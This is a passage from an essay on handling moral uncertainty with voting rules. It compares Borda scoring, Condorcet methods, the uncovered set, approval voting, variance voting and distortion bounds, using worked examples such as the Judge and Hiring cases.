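- It satisfies *positive responsiveness*. If some voters raise x relative to y and none lower it, x can't fall relative to y in the result, and it must move ahead if the two were tied. The change must also be continuous, so x can't overtake y without passing through a tie.
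- It satisfies *ranking consistency*. If several separate groups all arrive at the same overall ranking, with no ties, the option at the top of it also comes top for the combined group.

Ranking consistency is much weaker than Young's consistency, and nearly every standard voting method satisfies it. The theorem also assumes a finite number of options, voters who are never indifferent, and a continuum of voters, so any fraction of the electorate can hold a given ranking. The continuum suits moral uncertainty because credences can also take any value. The assumption that voters are never indifferent is less convenient, but Maskin conjectures that the theorem also holds when voters rank options as tied.

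The Hiring Decision shows how the proof works. Suppose its three rankings had equal weight. Anonymity and neutrality imply that all three applicants would tie. Two of the rankings (A, B, C and C, A, B) put A directly above B, while the third puts B two places above A. Modified independence implies that moving weight between those two rankings can't affect the order of A and B. So A and B tie whenever the two rankings together have two thirds of the weight, and positive responsiveness puts A ahead when they have more.

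Borda scoring gives the same two-thirds threshold, because A gains one point on B from each of the two rankings and loses two points from the third. In Jason's actual case, rankings with 70% of the weight put A directly above B, and rankings with 70% put C directly above A. Rankings with only 60% put B directly above C, which is below the threshold, so C finishes ahead of B and the result is C, A, B. Majority voting sets the threshold at one half, and all three figures exceed that, so it produces a cycle.

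### Three options and four

The theorem fails without ranking consistency when there are three options. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs a rule for three candidates that satisfies all of Maskin's other conditions and sometimes reverses the Borda result. The construction works for a continuum of voters, and a version without the continuity requirement works for any large enough finite number of voters.

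The six possible rankings of A, B and C fall into two groups of rotations. One group contains ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other contains their reversals. The rule multiplies each ballot's Borda points by the sum of 2 and the fraction of all ballots in its group, so a ballot counts for more when many others share its cyclic order.

In Gendler's example with 31 voters, 19 rank A one place above B, 8 rank B two places above A, and 4 rank B one place above A. Under Borda scoring, A gains 19 points against B and loses 20, so B wins by one point. But the 19 and the 8 belong to one group of rotations, whose multiplier is 2 + 27/31, and the 4 belong to the other, whose multiplier is 2 + 4/31. A has a net gain of 3 points in the larger group and a net loss of 4 in the smaller. Applying each group's multiplier puts A ahead by 3/31 of a point.

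This rule satisfies modified independence because, with three options, the gap between A and B on a ballot shows which group the ballot belongs to. But it's hard to see any moral reason for a rule that gives utilitarianism more weight because other theories happen to rank the options in the same cyclic order.

No such rules exist with four or more options. Gendler (2025), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, assumes that rankings are strict and that the method works for every combination of them. The paper also assumes anonymity, neutrality and modified independence, but not ranking consistency. With infinitely many voters, these conditions imply that the order of any two options depends only on the difference between their Borda scores.

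If we also require the result to respect unanimous preferences, only Borda scoring remains. If we instead require a weak form of positive responsiveness, only Borda scoring and the rule that always declares a tie remain. Without either requirement there are strange exceptions, but their construction relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that implies the existence of sets nobody can explicitly describe. These exceptions can't arise with a finite number of voters, where the basic conditions leave only three rules: Borda scoring, its exact reverse, and the rule that always declares a tie.

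Anyone who accepts modified independence for four or more options has hardly any alternative to Borda scoring. Defenders of Condorcet methods have to reject modified independence or give up on having a complete ranking for every set of options. They can reasonably doubt that the number of options between x and y is evidence of anything when a theory only ranks options.

### The uncovered set

Tarsney argues that Borda scoring assigns ordinal theories intensities they don't have, and he doubts that measuring the size of options can stop its results from depending on how we list them. He recommends a Condorcet method called the *McKelvey uncovered set*, which only separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones, without ranking them all or using the size of any margin.

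Option A *covers* option B if A beats B, beats everything B beats, and at least ties with everything B ties with. An option is acceptable if nothing covers it. A Condorcet winner covers every other option, so the retrial, which is the Condorcet winner in the Judge case, is the only acceptable option there.

This rule handles Tactical Decisions well. Before Jane's credences change, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. B covers C, because B beats both C and D, and D is the only option that C beats. No other option is covered, so A, B and D are acceptable. After the change, D beats B. A now covers B, because A beats both B and C, and C is the only option that B beats. B no longer covers C, because C beats D and B does not, so the acceptable options are A, C and D. The change gave more credence to thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, and the acceptable options now include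 that theory's first choice, C, instead of its third, B.

The uncovered set improves on the Simpson–Kramer method for a general reason. When a theory gains credence, any pairwise contest whose result changes must shift toward the option that theory ranks higher. The Simpson–Kramer method goes wrong by comparing the sizes of defeats in different contests, which the uncovered set never does. Tarsney concludes that the uncovered set mostly escapes the updating objection.

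The uncovered set can violate Updating Consistency when there are five options. Suppose a theory ranks them A, B, C, D, E, and credence in that theory rises just enough to change the results of two close contests, B against C and D against E.

| Option | Beats before | Beats after |
|---|---|---|
| A | C, D | C, D |
| B | A, D | A, C, D |
| C | B, E | E |
| D | C | C, E |
| E | A, B, D | A, B |

Before the change, A is acceptable and covers D. Afterwards, B covers A because B beats A, C and D. D becomes acceptable because only A and B beat it, and neither beats E. Giving the theory more credence has therefore made its top-ranked option unacceptable and its fourth-ranked option acceptable.

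The more common problem is that the uncovered set often gives little guidance. In Tactical Decisions it leaves Jane with three of her four options, including the hospital bombing. In the Hiring Decision it permits hiring any of the three applicants, because each beats one rival and loses to the other. It ignores the fact that Jason has 40% credence in C's ranking and 30% in each of the other two, which the Simpson–Kramer method and Borda scoring both use. Like every Condorcet method, it also lets a value system with more than half the weight decide the outcome alone.

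### Approval voting and incomplete rankings

All of these rules, as MacAskill and colleagues apply them, need a complete ranking from every theory, but some moral theories don't provide one. A theory might hold that saving a species and saving a language are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. MacAskill and colleagues set such theories aside in their chapter on the Borda rule.

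We can apply the Borda formula to an incomplete ranking, but the resulting scores are questionable. Suppose a theory ranks a larger donation to the species above a smaller one, and treats both as incomparable with saving the language. The larger donation has one option below it and scores 1, the smaller has one above it and scores −1, and saving the language scores 0. The formula therefore places saving the language between the two donations, although according to the theory it is neither worse than the larger donation nor better than the smaller one.

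Lee Elkin proposes approval voting for theories that leave some options unranked. Under approval voting, each theory either approves an option or doesn't, and the option's score is the total weight of the theories that approve it. In the example, the theory could approve every option that it doesn't rank below another. The larger donation and the language would then each receive the theory's full weight, and the smaller donation would receive nothing, without any need to compare the species with the language.

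Approval voting also satisfies Updating Consistency, as long as a theory that approves an option also approves everything it ranks higher. The proof is the same as for Borda scoring, because both rules add up weighted points.

Approval voting ignores all differences between options in the same group, and the result can depend heavily on where a theory draws the line between the two groups. If each of Julia's three theories approves only its first choice, approval voting becomes My Favourite Option and picks the guilty verdict. If each approves its top two, the retrial wins with 100%, followed by the innocent verdict with 65%. A ranking alone doesn't determine where the line belongs, and Maskin classes approval voting among the methods that rely on more than ordinal information. It fits best where a theory draws the line itself, as Kantianism does if it is read as only sorting acts into two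 groups.

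## The intensities that Borda scoring assumes

A ranking gives the order of options but not the size of the gaps between them. To get numbers that can be added, Borda scoring treats every step from one place to the next as the same size. If a theory already has its own intensities, these equal steps replace them.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with two theories of equal weight. Theory 1 gives options A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0, and theory 2 gives them 0, 90 and 100. The theories share no unit, so theory 2's larger values have no significance. Lockhart's method, which gives every theory the same range, divides theory 2's values by ten.

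| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2, rescaled | Average | Weighted Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

B looks like an excellent compromise, because each theory puts it nine tenths of the way from its worst option to its best. But the two theories have equal weight and rank the options in exactly opposite orders, so all three options tie under Borda scoring.

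If B's value drops to 1 on theory 1 and to 10 on theory 2, both rankings stay the same, and so do the tied Borda scores. But B's average falls from 9 to 1 while A and C stay at 5, so B goes from the best compromise to the worst. We can see that something is wrong even without a common unit, because each theory, taken alone, now puts B only a tenth of the way up its own scale.

### Borda scores as percentiles

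We can say exactly what Borda scoring puts in place of these values. Suppose every option has a size and the sizes total 1 (a *measure* over options). For a given theory, let b be the total size of the options below x, a the total size of those above it, and t the total size of those level with it, including x itself. The score of x is b − a. Since a + b + t = 1:

b − a = 2(b + t/2) − 1

The quantity b + t/2 is x's percentile, written as a fraction, with half of the options level with x counted as below it. The Borda score is twice this percentile, minus 1. This rescaling doesn't change the order of the totals, so the option with the highest weighted Borda score is also the one with the highest weighted average percentile. With three options of equal size and no ties, the percentiles are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, and the scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, a third of the familiar 2, 0 and −2.

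This makes Borda scoring a very strong kind of normalization. Lockhart's method fixes the top and bottom of each theory's scale and keeps the theory's relative spacing in between, so 10, 9 and 0 might become 1, 0.9 and 0. Borda scoring uses percentiles, which fix every position, so any strict ranking of a hundred equally sized options becomes the same hundred evenly spaced numbers, whatever the theory's own values were.

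If 99 of those options are donations to a good charity, each a dollar smaller than the last, and the hundredth is a massacre, the largest donation scores 98 steps above the smallest, which scores only one step above the massacre. An advantage of this flattening is that no theory can dominate a decision by assigning one option an astronomically high or low value.

### Does Borda scoring make ordinal theories cardinal?

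Tarsney (2017) argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that Borda scoring goes wrong even for theories without intensities, where the massacre example would be an unfair objection. A *cardinal* theory holds that the sizes of differences in value have meaning, and an ordinal theory denies this. Tarsney objects that Lockhart's method solves the problem only for someone who believes a cardinal substitute for the ordinal theory. He thinks Borda scoring also relies on such a substitute, though less explicitly.

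Tarsney grants that in elections, equal steps between ranks may roughly track how strong voters' preferences are. But if a moral theory has no hidden values, the steps have nothing to approximate. He asks why coming third from last should be worth exactly twice as much as coming second from last.

The "twice" comes from the simpler scoring, which gives the bottom three places 0, 1 and 2 points. With four options, the full formula gives them −3, −1 and 1, so the scores no longer have that ratio. Tarsney's point still holds, because the two steps are still equal and an ordinal theory provides no reason why they should be.

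MacAskill and colleagues could reply that the Borda rule is a way to reach a principled decision when theories can't be compared, not an account of how the theories actually compare. They make this point in response to a different objection, that normalizing within each decision produces comparisons that change from one decision to the next, but it works here too. A football league awards three points for a win and one for a draw without claiming that a win is three times as good. Nehring's *Impartial Ordinalism* (2023) similarly treats moral uncertainty as a decision problem for a single person who has only ordinal information, and allows that moral theories may be "intrinsically ordinal".

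We can also read Borda scores without assuming any intensities. In the Judge case, given Julia's credences, a retrial beats an expected 1.34 options and loses to an expected 0.66. The difference, 0.68, is the retrial's weighted Borda score. These figures come only from counting options and multiplying by credences, so Julia can accept them even if she believes that none of her theories has a cardinal scale.

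So the claim that Borda scoring must misdescribe ordinal theories seems wrong to me, because Borda scoring, as defined, ascribes no values to them. But Tarsney can still ask why a conscientious person should care how many other options the option she chooses is expected to beat. Julia can't answer that she agreed to the scoring system, as the members of a league could, because she has nobody to agree with.

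Borda argued for equal steps between places because a ranking gives no grounds for unequal ones. This makes equal steps the least arbitrary choice if we are going to award points for places. It doesn't show that we should add points at all, and someone who prefers the uncovered set will deny that we should.

The equal steps in Borda scoring can be right or wrong about intensities only if those intensities exist, and a truly ordinal theory has none. If two parties have strengths of preference but submit only rankings, equal steps are a guess about those strengths. The guess is unbiased if each party's values are independent draws from a uniform distribution, because the expected gaps between neighbouring places are then equal. If the values follow a bell curve and there are four or more options, the expected gaps are wider at the top and bottom of the ranking than in the middle.

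### Theories that supply intensities

MacAskill and colleagues themselves reject Borda scoring for theories on an interval scale. On theory 1, the gap between B and C is nine times the gap between A and B, but the Borda rule makes them equal. They object that the rule seems to misrepresent the theories and throws away information.

The first complaint is hard to reconcile with the defence above, since scores that don't describe theories can't misrepresent them. The second complaint is enough by itself, because someone who knows that B is almost as good as A on theory 1 has no reason to decide as if she didn't know it.

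For these theories they recommend *variance voting*. We rescale each theory's values, keeping the proportions between them, so that their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is the same for every theory. Then we multiply by the weights and add, as usual. In the example with A, B and C, this picks B, as equal ranges do, because the two theories' values are mirror images of each other.

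MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance to range because the range depends only on a theory's two most extreme options. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which no option can be better than saving 10 billion lives or worse than forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If both theories have the same range over all possible options, a lie is as bad according to the ban as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is according to the utilitarian theory. Sophie would then have to tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even though a lie would save her family. They add that this would be so even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%.

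Giving the theories equal variances avoids this. The absolutist theory puts nearly every option at one end of its scale or the other, so its values have a high variance for their range. Equalizing the variances therefore shrinks that range relative to utilitarianism's.

A more general argument also supports using variance. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence on a decision. If we plot a theory's values as a point, with one axis for each option, the distance from that point to the nearest point that represents such a theory is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. MacAskill and colleagues therefore treat equal variance as the way to give theories with equal credence an "equal say".

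### Combining the two kinds of theory

Someone might have credence in Kant's ethics, read as a pure ranking, and also in utilitarianism. One way to handle this mixture is a *multi-step procedure*, in which we first combine the theories that share a unit, using all their intensities, and then treat the result as a single voter alongside the ordinal theories.

Tarsney defends a procedure like this with the case of Dorothy, who can save five people from a runaway truck by destroying it. This would kill the innocent driver and destroy some priceless works of art. She has 30% credence in a theory on which only happiness matters, which assigns −30 to destroying the truck and −100 to doing nothing. She has another 30% in a theory on which beauty matters too, which assigns −230 and −100 on the same scale. She also has 25% credence in a theory that requires her to destroy the truck and 15% in one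 that forbids it.

A simple count favours destroying the truck by 55% to 45%. But when the first two theories are combined and weighted by credence, doing nothing scores −60 and destroying the truck scores −78. If we enter these two theories as one voter with 60% of the weight, that voter and the fourth theory both favour doing nothing, which wins with 75%. The large loss of beauty now affects the result, and nobody had to invent values for the third and fourth theories.

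Problems arise when the combined voter gains or loses a majority. Tarsney reports that MacAskill once favoured a multi-step procedure but gave it up in his doctoral thesis because it violates Updating Consistency. For example, suppose an ordinal theory ranks Y above X, while two interval-scale theories with a common unit disagree.

| Theory | Value of X | Value of Y | Credence before | Credence after |
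|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | ranks Y above X | | 52% | 39% |
| First interval-scale | 10 | 0 | 28% | 21% |
| Second interval-scale | 0 | 4 | 20% | 40% |

Before the change, the ordinal theory has a majority of the credence, and Y wins. Then credence in the second interval-scale theory doubles, and the other credences shrink in proportion. The two interval-scale theories now have 61% of the credence and together favour X by 2.1 to 1.6, so X wins. Y loses because a theory that ranks it first gained credence, even though theories with 79% of the credence now rank it first.

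Tarsney accepts that this is a drawback but thinks it is smaller than it looks. The combined interval-scale theories may favour X only slightly, but we can't say that the ordinal theory favours Y by more, because its differences have no size. He also thinks the procedure explains why crossing a threshold should matter, and that the alternatives are worse. I find the example harder to accept than he does, since the only change was that Y gained support.

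The *one-step procedure* avoids the threshold. It uses Borda scores for the ordinal theories and actual values for the interval-scale ones, rescales each set of numbers to the same variance, and adds everything up at once. If the rescaling doesn't depend on the credences, the procedure satisfies Updating Consistency for the same reason Borda scoring does. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that allowing a one-step procedure may be an extra advantage of the Borda rule.

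Suppose we give half the weight to theory 1, with its values of 10, 9 and 0, and half to an ordinal theory that ranks the options C, B, A. Subtracting each theory's mean and rescaling to a variance of 1 gives the following figures.

| Option | Theory 1 | Ordinal theory | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | −1.22 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.59 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C | −1.41 | 1.22 | −0.09 |

B wins. If theory 1 gave B a value of 1 instead of 9, C would win and B would come last. Unlike pure Borda scoring, the procedure therefore responds to theory 1's intensities.

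It also makes Tarsney's objection more pressing, because the ordinal theory's equal steps are now added to real intensities. If we represented its ranking by 0, 1 and 10 for A, B and C, the order would be the same, but all three options would tie. B's win therefore depends on a choice of numbers that the ordinal theory does not support.

Equalizing variances also changes how Borda scoring treats ties. A strict ranking of three options gives scores of 2, 0 and −2, with a variance of 8/3. A theory that ranks one option first and ties the other two gives scores of 2, −1 and −1, with a variance of 2. Equalizing the variances means multiplying the second theory's scores by about 1.15 relative to the first's.

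Equalizing the variances can reverse a result. In the version of Julia's case with ties, the retrial beat the guilty verdict 35 to 20, but with equal variances the guilty verdict wins about 37 to 26. Tarsney notes that theories with many ties gain influence from the adjustment, and objects that a purely ordinal ranking has no variance to equalize. MacAskill can again answer that the variance belongs to the scores, not the theory, but it is hard to say which verdict Julia should prefer on that basis.

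### A series of choices that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson's objection about series of choices needs no comparison between theories, because it uses only each theory's own values.

Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new paper will soon raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. She thinks the paper is equally likely to support either theory. After her credence changes, she will choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky option, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other.

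With only two options, the better one scores 1 on each theory and the worse one scores −1. The risky option therefore gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the safe one gets −0.2. Under Borda scoring, she takes the risk whatever the news is.

Suppose theory 1 is true. Before the news arrives, the probability that the paper will support theory 1 is 0.6, so the expected value of always taking the risk is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always playing safe is worth 4. The calculation for theory 2 is identical, so she knows from the start that the plan she will follow is worse than always playing safe, whichever theory is correct. In general, if the news shifts her credence by ε, the risky plan is worth 3 + 4ε on each theory, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4.

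The risky option gains 1 if things go well and loses 3 if they don't. With only two options, a ranking doesn't show this difference in size. Neither does an interval scale, because it only lets us compare gaps with one another, and two options have only one gap. Rescaling within each choice to equal ranges or equal variances therefore leads to the same mistake.

Gustafsson's second example removes a feature that may seem odd, which is that the news determines which choice she faces. Instead, a random event unconnected with the news decides which theory the risky option will favour. The risky option is worth 7 on the theory it favours and 1 on the other, and the safe option is worth 6 on both. She takes the risk only when the news and the random event favour the same theory. With a shift of 0.1, her plan has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always playing safe.

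One possible reply is that she should rank whole plans at the start and stick to the winner. Borda scoring gives the right answer when applied to plans in the first example. Theory 1 ranks the plans in this order, from best to worst: taking the risk only if the paper supports theory 1, always playing safe, always taking the risk, and taking the risk only if the paper supports theory 2. Theory 2 swaps the first and last. With equal weights, always playing safe scores 1, always taking the risk scores −1, and the other two plans score 0.

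Gustafsson rejects this reply because it requires her to ignore what she has learned about morality since making the plan. It also makes her choice depend on options she can no longer reach. He considers another reply, that Borda scores should be calculated over all possible options instead of only the available ones. But there seem to be infinitely many possible options, so infinitely many may rank above or below a given one. A measure over options would remove the infinities, though he thinks defenders of this approach haven't justified any particular measure.

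Adding up values avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate between the theories stays fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary. Let one unit on theory 2 count as k units on theory 1. When the paper supports theory 1, the risk is worth taking only if 0.6 × 1 exceeds 0.4 × 3k, so k must be below 0.5. When it supports theory 2, k must be above 2. No k meets both conditions, so she takes the risk in at most one of the two cases. Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected moral value might still be the best approach, even though the unit is arbitrary.

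His examples assume that both theories have interval scales. Figures like 3.4 and 4 have no meaning on a purely ordinal theory, so the argument doesn't directly apply to the cases where MacAskill and colleagues recommend Borda scoring. It does apply to variance voting when we rescale within each choice. An ordinal theory might still rank plans whose results are uncertain. If both theories ranked always playing safe above always taking the risk, but the Borda rule required taking the risk at each choice, the same conflict would arise without any intensities.

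## How much is lost when intensity is left out

The equal steps of Borda scoring are right on average when values are uniformly distributed, but other distributions require different steps. In *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) treat each person's value for each option as a random draw and work out the best points for each distribution.

Suppose there are three options, and each value is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Anyone who sees only a ranking should expect the first option to be worth 3/4, the second 1/2 and the third 1/4, because these are the averages for the highest, middle and lowest of three such draws. With n options, the expected values from last place to first are 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on, up to n/(n + 1). Borda points rise in equal steps too, so the Borda winner is the option with the highest expected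 total value.

This is a special case of a theorem that Apesteguia and colleagues prove for a very wide range of distributions. The rule with the highest expected total is always a scoring rule in which the points for each place equal the expected value of the option in that place. If someone ranks an option second, its expected value to that person is the average value of a second-placed option, whatever anyone else thinks of it. Adding these averages over everyone gives the option's expected total. This also works if value systems have different weights, since we can multiply each average by that system's weight before adding.

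### When first places deserve more

In an exponential distribution, small values are common and larger ones are increasingly rare. The lifetimes of light bulbs follow this distribution if an old bulb is as likely as a new one to last another month. If the mean lifetime is a year, then on average the first of three bulbs fails after 1/3 of a year, the second fails half a year later, at 5/6, and the last fails a full year after that, at 11/6.

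If the values of three options follow this distribution, third place is worth 1/3, second place 5/6 and first place 11/6. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best points are 0, 1/3 and 1, while Borda scoring uses 0, 1/2 and 1. The best points give first places more weight relative to second places, which can change a decision. In the Judge case, utilitarianism needed about 60% of Julia's credence for the guilty verdict to win under Borda scoring. With points of 0, 1/3 and 1, it would need only about 51%. The mismatch grows with the number of options. With ten, the expected gap between first and second place is nine times the gap between ninth and tenth.

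The stakes can be even more uneven. Suppose every value is at least 1 and the chance that it exceeds v is 1/v², so one value in a hundred is above 10 and one in ten thousand is above 100. The expected values of three options, from worst to best, are 1.2, 1.6 and 3.2. If last place gets no points, second place should get only a fifth of the points for first. As very large values become more common, second place should get even less, and the best rule approaches My Favourite Option.

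Value systems with a few enormous stakes lose the most from Borda scoring because most of what is at stake for them depends on getting their first choice. Borda scoring will give one value system its second choice instead of its first if that gives two others their second choice instead of their third, since the total is one rank lost and two gained. With the lopsided values above, this trade has an expected loss of 1.6 and an expected gain of only 0.8.

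Apesteguia and colleagues show that when high values are more common than low ones, the best scoring rule has larger point gaps between lower places than between higher ones. If most options are fairly good and a few are catastrophic, avoiding last place matters more than getting first place instead of second.

The best points for each rank also depend on the goal. Instead of maximizing the total value, we could choose the option whose lowest value to anyone is as high as possible. For this goal, with three options and a uniform distribution, an approximate formula in the same paper gives second place 3/4 of the points for first, which favours compromises more than Borda scoring does.

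### What the average-case argument assumes

The theorem requires everyone's values to come from the same distribution on a common scale. If one value system's values range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 10, the second system's points should be ten times as large. The rankings don't show this difference, so the argument for equal steps assumes that the value systems have similar amounts at stake.

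It also assumes that the values of different options are independent, which is false when some options are nearly alike. A gift of $5,000 and a gift of $4,999 to the same charity are always close in value, so we know before seeing any ranking that the step between them is small.

Maskin relies on a weaker claim that doesn't need a uniform distribution. He imagines an observer who may know from surveys how voters' values are distributed but sees only each voter's ranking. If the values are independent draws from one distribution and a voter ranks x above y, the expected difference between that voter's values for x and y is larger when a third option is ranked between them. Borda scoring therefore correctly assigns a larger gap in that case, though the size of the increase may be wrong.

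With many value systems, leaving out intensity can cause no loss, whatever the shape of the distribution. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) considers options with different average values, where individual values vary randomly around each average. If this variation is independent and follows the same distribution for every option, then under mild conditions the Borda order matches the order of the averages. This holds even for exponential variation. It is no longer guaranteed if some options are more divisive than others, such as one that most value systems slightly dislike and a few consider enormously important.

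### The same rankings with opposite answers

Three value systems with equal weight rank four options as follows:

- a, x, b, c
- b, x, c, a
- c, x, a, b

Suppose three value systems all rank option x second, while options a, b and c each come first once, third once and last once. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last, x gets 6 points and the others get 4 each, so Borda scoring picks x. But if each system values its first choice at 1 and everything else at almost nothing, with differences just large enough to keep the order, then a, b and c each have a total value of about 1, while x has a total value close to 0.

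Now suppose x is worth 0.99 to every value system and the two options below it are still worth almost nothing. The total for x is 2.97, nearly three times the total for any other option. The rankings are the same in both cases, so any purely ordinal rule must give the same answer in both. Picking x loses nearly all the available value in the first case, and picking a loses about two thirds of it in the second.

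If we know how values are distributed, we can still say which choice is better on average. The table gives the expected totals for a uniform distribution, an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance that a value exceeds v is 1/v².

| Distribution | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place | Total for x | Total for a, b or c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
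| Uniform | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Exponential | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 2.92 |
| Lopsided | 3.66 | 1.83 | 1.37 | 1.14 | 5.49 | 6.17 |

Borda scoring makes the better choice in the first two rows, although its points are exactly right only in the first. In the third row, x is the worst of the four options.

### Distortion

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced a way to measure the worst case. The *distortion* of a rule is the highest possible value of this ratio, over all sets of rankings and all values that fit them:

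Distortion = worst case of (total value of the best option / total value of the option the rule picks)

A distortion of 3 means the option the rule picks always has at least a third of the best available total value. If values could be any size, no ordinal rule would have a finite distortion, because one value system's stakes could be a million times larger than another's. Much of the research therefore makes the *unit-sum* assumption that values are never negative and that the values each system assigns to the options add up to 1.

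Leaving out intensity can cause a large loss even when there are only two options. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives an example in which half the voters prefer a to b and the other half prefer b to a. A rule has to pick one of them, say a. But the voters who prefer a might be almost indifferent, valuing each option at about 1/2, while the others value b at 1 and a at 0. The average value is then about 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b, so the rule gets only about a third of the value that b would have given.

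Borda scoring does much worse. In the four-option example, the value of x can be as close to zero as we like while each value system's values still add up to 1. The ratio between a and x therefore has no upper limit, and neither does the distortion of Borda scoring. The survey credits this result to Procaccia and Rosenschein. Under the unit-sum assumption, an option ranked first among n options must be worth at least 1/n, but one ranked second may be worth nothing. The Borda winner may be an option that no value system ranks first, so the assumption doesn't guarantee it any value.

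My Favourite Option, which voting theorists call plurality, has finite distortion. With n options, the option with the most first-place weight has at least 1/n of it. The value systems that rank it first each value it at 1/n or more, so its weighted total is at least 1/n². No option can have a total above 1, so the distortion is at most n².

Anshelevich and colleagues also explain why no deterministic rule (one that never uses chance) can do much better. Suppose n − 2 options share the first places equally and the other two options each take half of the second places. If the rule picks an option with first places, its supporters might value all n options equally and everyone else might value it at nothing. If the rule picks an option with second places, nearly everyone who ranks it there might care only about their first choice. Either way, an unchosen option with second places could be worth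 1/2 to half of the voters. The resulting ratio is n(n − 2)/4, or 20 for ten options.

So My Favourite Option, which ignores everything below first place, is the best deterministic rule by this measure, up to a constant factor. This is weak support for the rule, since with ten options the n² bound guarantees only a hundredth of the best total. The result mostly shows how little we can guarantee about value from rankings when we make no assumption about which values are likely.

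Rules that use chance give better guarantees. In the two-option example, tossing a coin between a and b gives an expected value of 1/2, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. In the four-option example, a lottery that picks x half the time and otherwise picks a, b or c at random achieves about half of the best total in the first case and two thirds in the second.

The survey describes a simple rule of this kind by Boutilier and colleagues. Half the time, the rule picks an option uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks each option with probability proportional to its score, which is 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. The rule's distortion grows roughly as √n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no randomized rule's distortion can grow more slowly than √n. With 100 options, √n is 10 and n² is 10,000, although both figures leave out constant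 factors.

These guarantees hold only on average over the lottery. Parties who expect to make many decisions together may accept that, but it is a strange basis for Julia's verdict, since she would have to be willing to convict a man she believes is innocent because of a coin flip.

### Values as distances

Distortion is much lower if we can place voters and options in a common space, where options further from a voter are worse for that voter. Political scientists model elections this way, with axes such as liberal to conservative. A rule's distortion is then the voters' total distance to the option it picks, divided by their total distance to the best option. This *metric* assumption excludes many of the worst cases, because two options close to the same voter must also be close to each other.

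Under this assumption, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. Anshelevich and colleagues report that Gkatzelis and colleagues designed a rule in 2020 that achieves 3. The Copeland rule, a Condorcet method that picks the option that wins the most pairwise contests, has a distortion of 5. Neither figure depends on the number of options.

The distortion of Borda scoring is 2n − 1 for n options, according to *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*. Distortion is the largest possible ratio of the voters' average distance from the winner to their average distance from the best option. With ten options, it is 19. Suppose option a is at one point, and b and the other eight options are together at another point, one unit away. Ninety percent of the voters are exactly where a is, and they rank a first and b second. The other 10% are halfway between the two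 points, so every option is equally far from them, and they rank b first and a last. Borda scoring gives 9 points for first place, 8 for second and 0 for last, so a and b tie with an average of 8.1 points per voter. If the tie is broken in favor of b, the voters' average distance from the winner is 0.95, which is 19 times their average distance of 0.05 from a.

If 90% of voters are at option a and 10% are halfway between a and b, the two options tie with an average of 8.1 Borda points each. Yet the voters' average distance is 0.95 to b and 0.05 to a, a ratio of 19. If slightly more than 10% are at the halfway point, b wins outright, although nearly 90% are still at a. The halfway voters barely care whether a or b wins, but they rank eight options between b and a, so Borda scoring counts their preference for b as nine steps.

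Changing the number of points for each place can't fully solve the problem, because the survey reports that the metric distortion of every scoring rule grows with the number of options. Randomization helps only a little. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) gives 2.1248 as the best known upper bound for randomized rules and shows that none can go below 2.11264. The best possible figure is 3 for randomized rules that use only pairwise margins, which are all that Borda scoring uses.

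The metric assumption suits parties who disagree about how much of a budget to save, because their ideal amounts and the available options all lie on one line. It is harder to apply to moral theories, because no obvious space contains both Kant's ethics and an option such as a retrial, and the calculation requires adding the distance between those two to the distance between utilitarianism and the retrial.

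### What distortion means for theories that only rank

All of these bounds assume that we can add values across value systems. For a purely ordinal theory, the ratio that defines distortion has no meaning, so high distortion is no objection to using Borda scoring. But the possible loss should matter to anyone who thinks that even Kant's ethics must treat bombing a school as enormously worse than giving one dollar less to charity.

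The unit-sum assumption also requires more than an interval scale, so the bounds that depend on it need a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. The welfarist values 10, 9 and 0 become about 0.53, 0.47 and 0 when we rescale them to add up to 1. An interval scale has no fixed zero, so we could add 100 to each value and start with 110, 109 and 100, which become about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.31. The welfarist has a strong interest in avoiding wilderness in the first version and is nearly indifferent in the second.

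### When rankings are noisy

The unlimited distortion of Borda scoring under the unit-sum assumption depends on voters ranking options perfectly, even when they barely care about the difference. People make mistakes, and they are more likely to reverse two options they value almost equally. Across many people, the frequency of reversals is therefore evidence of preference intensity.

In the four-option example, suppose a large population divides into three equal groups, each valuing only its first choice. If people order the other three options at random, x will no longer come second every time. Its Borda score will fall below those of a, b and c, as it should, because nobody values x. If x still consistently came second, that would be evidence that people did value it.

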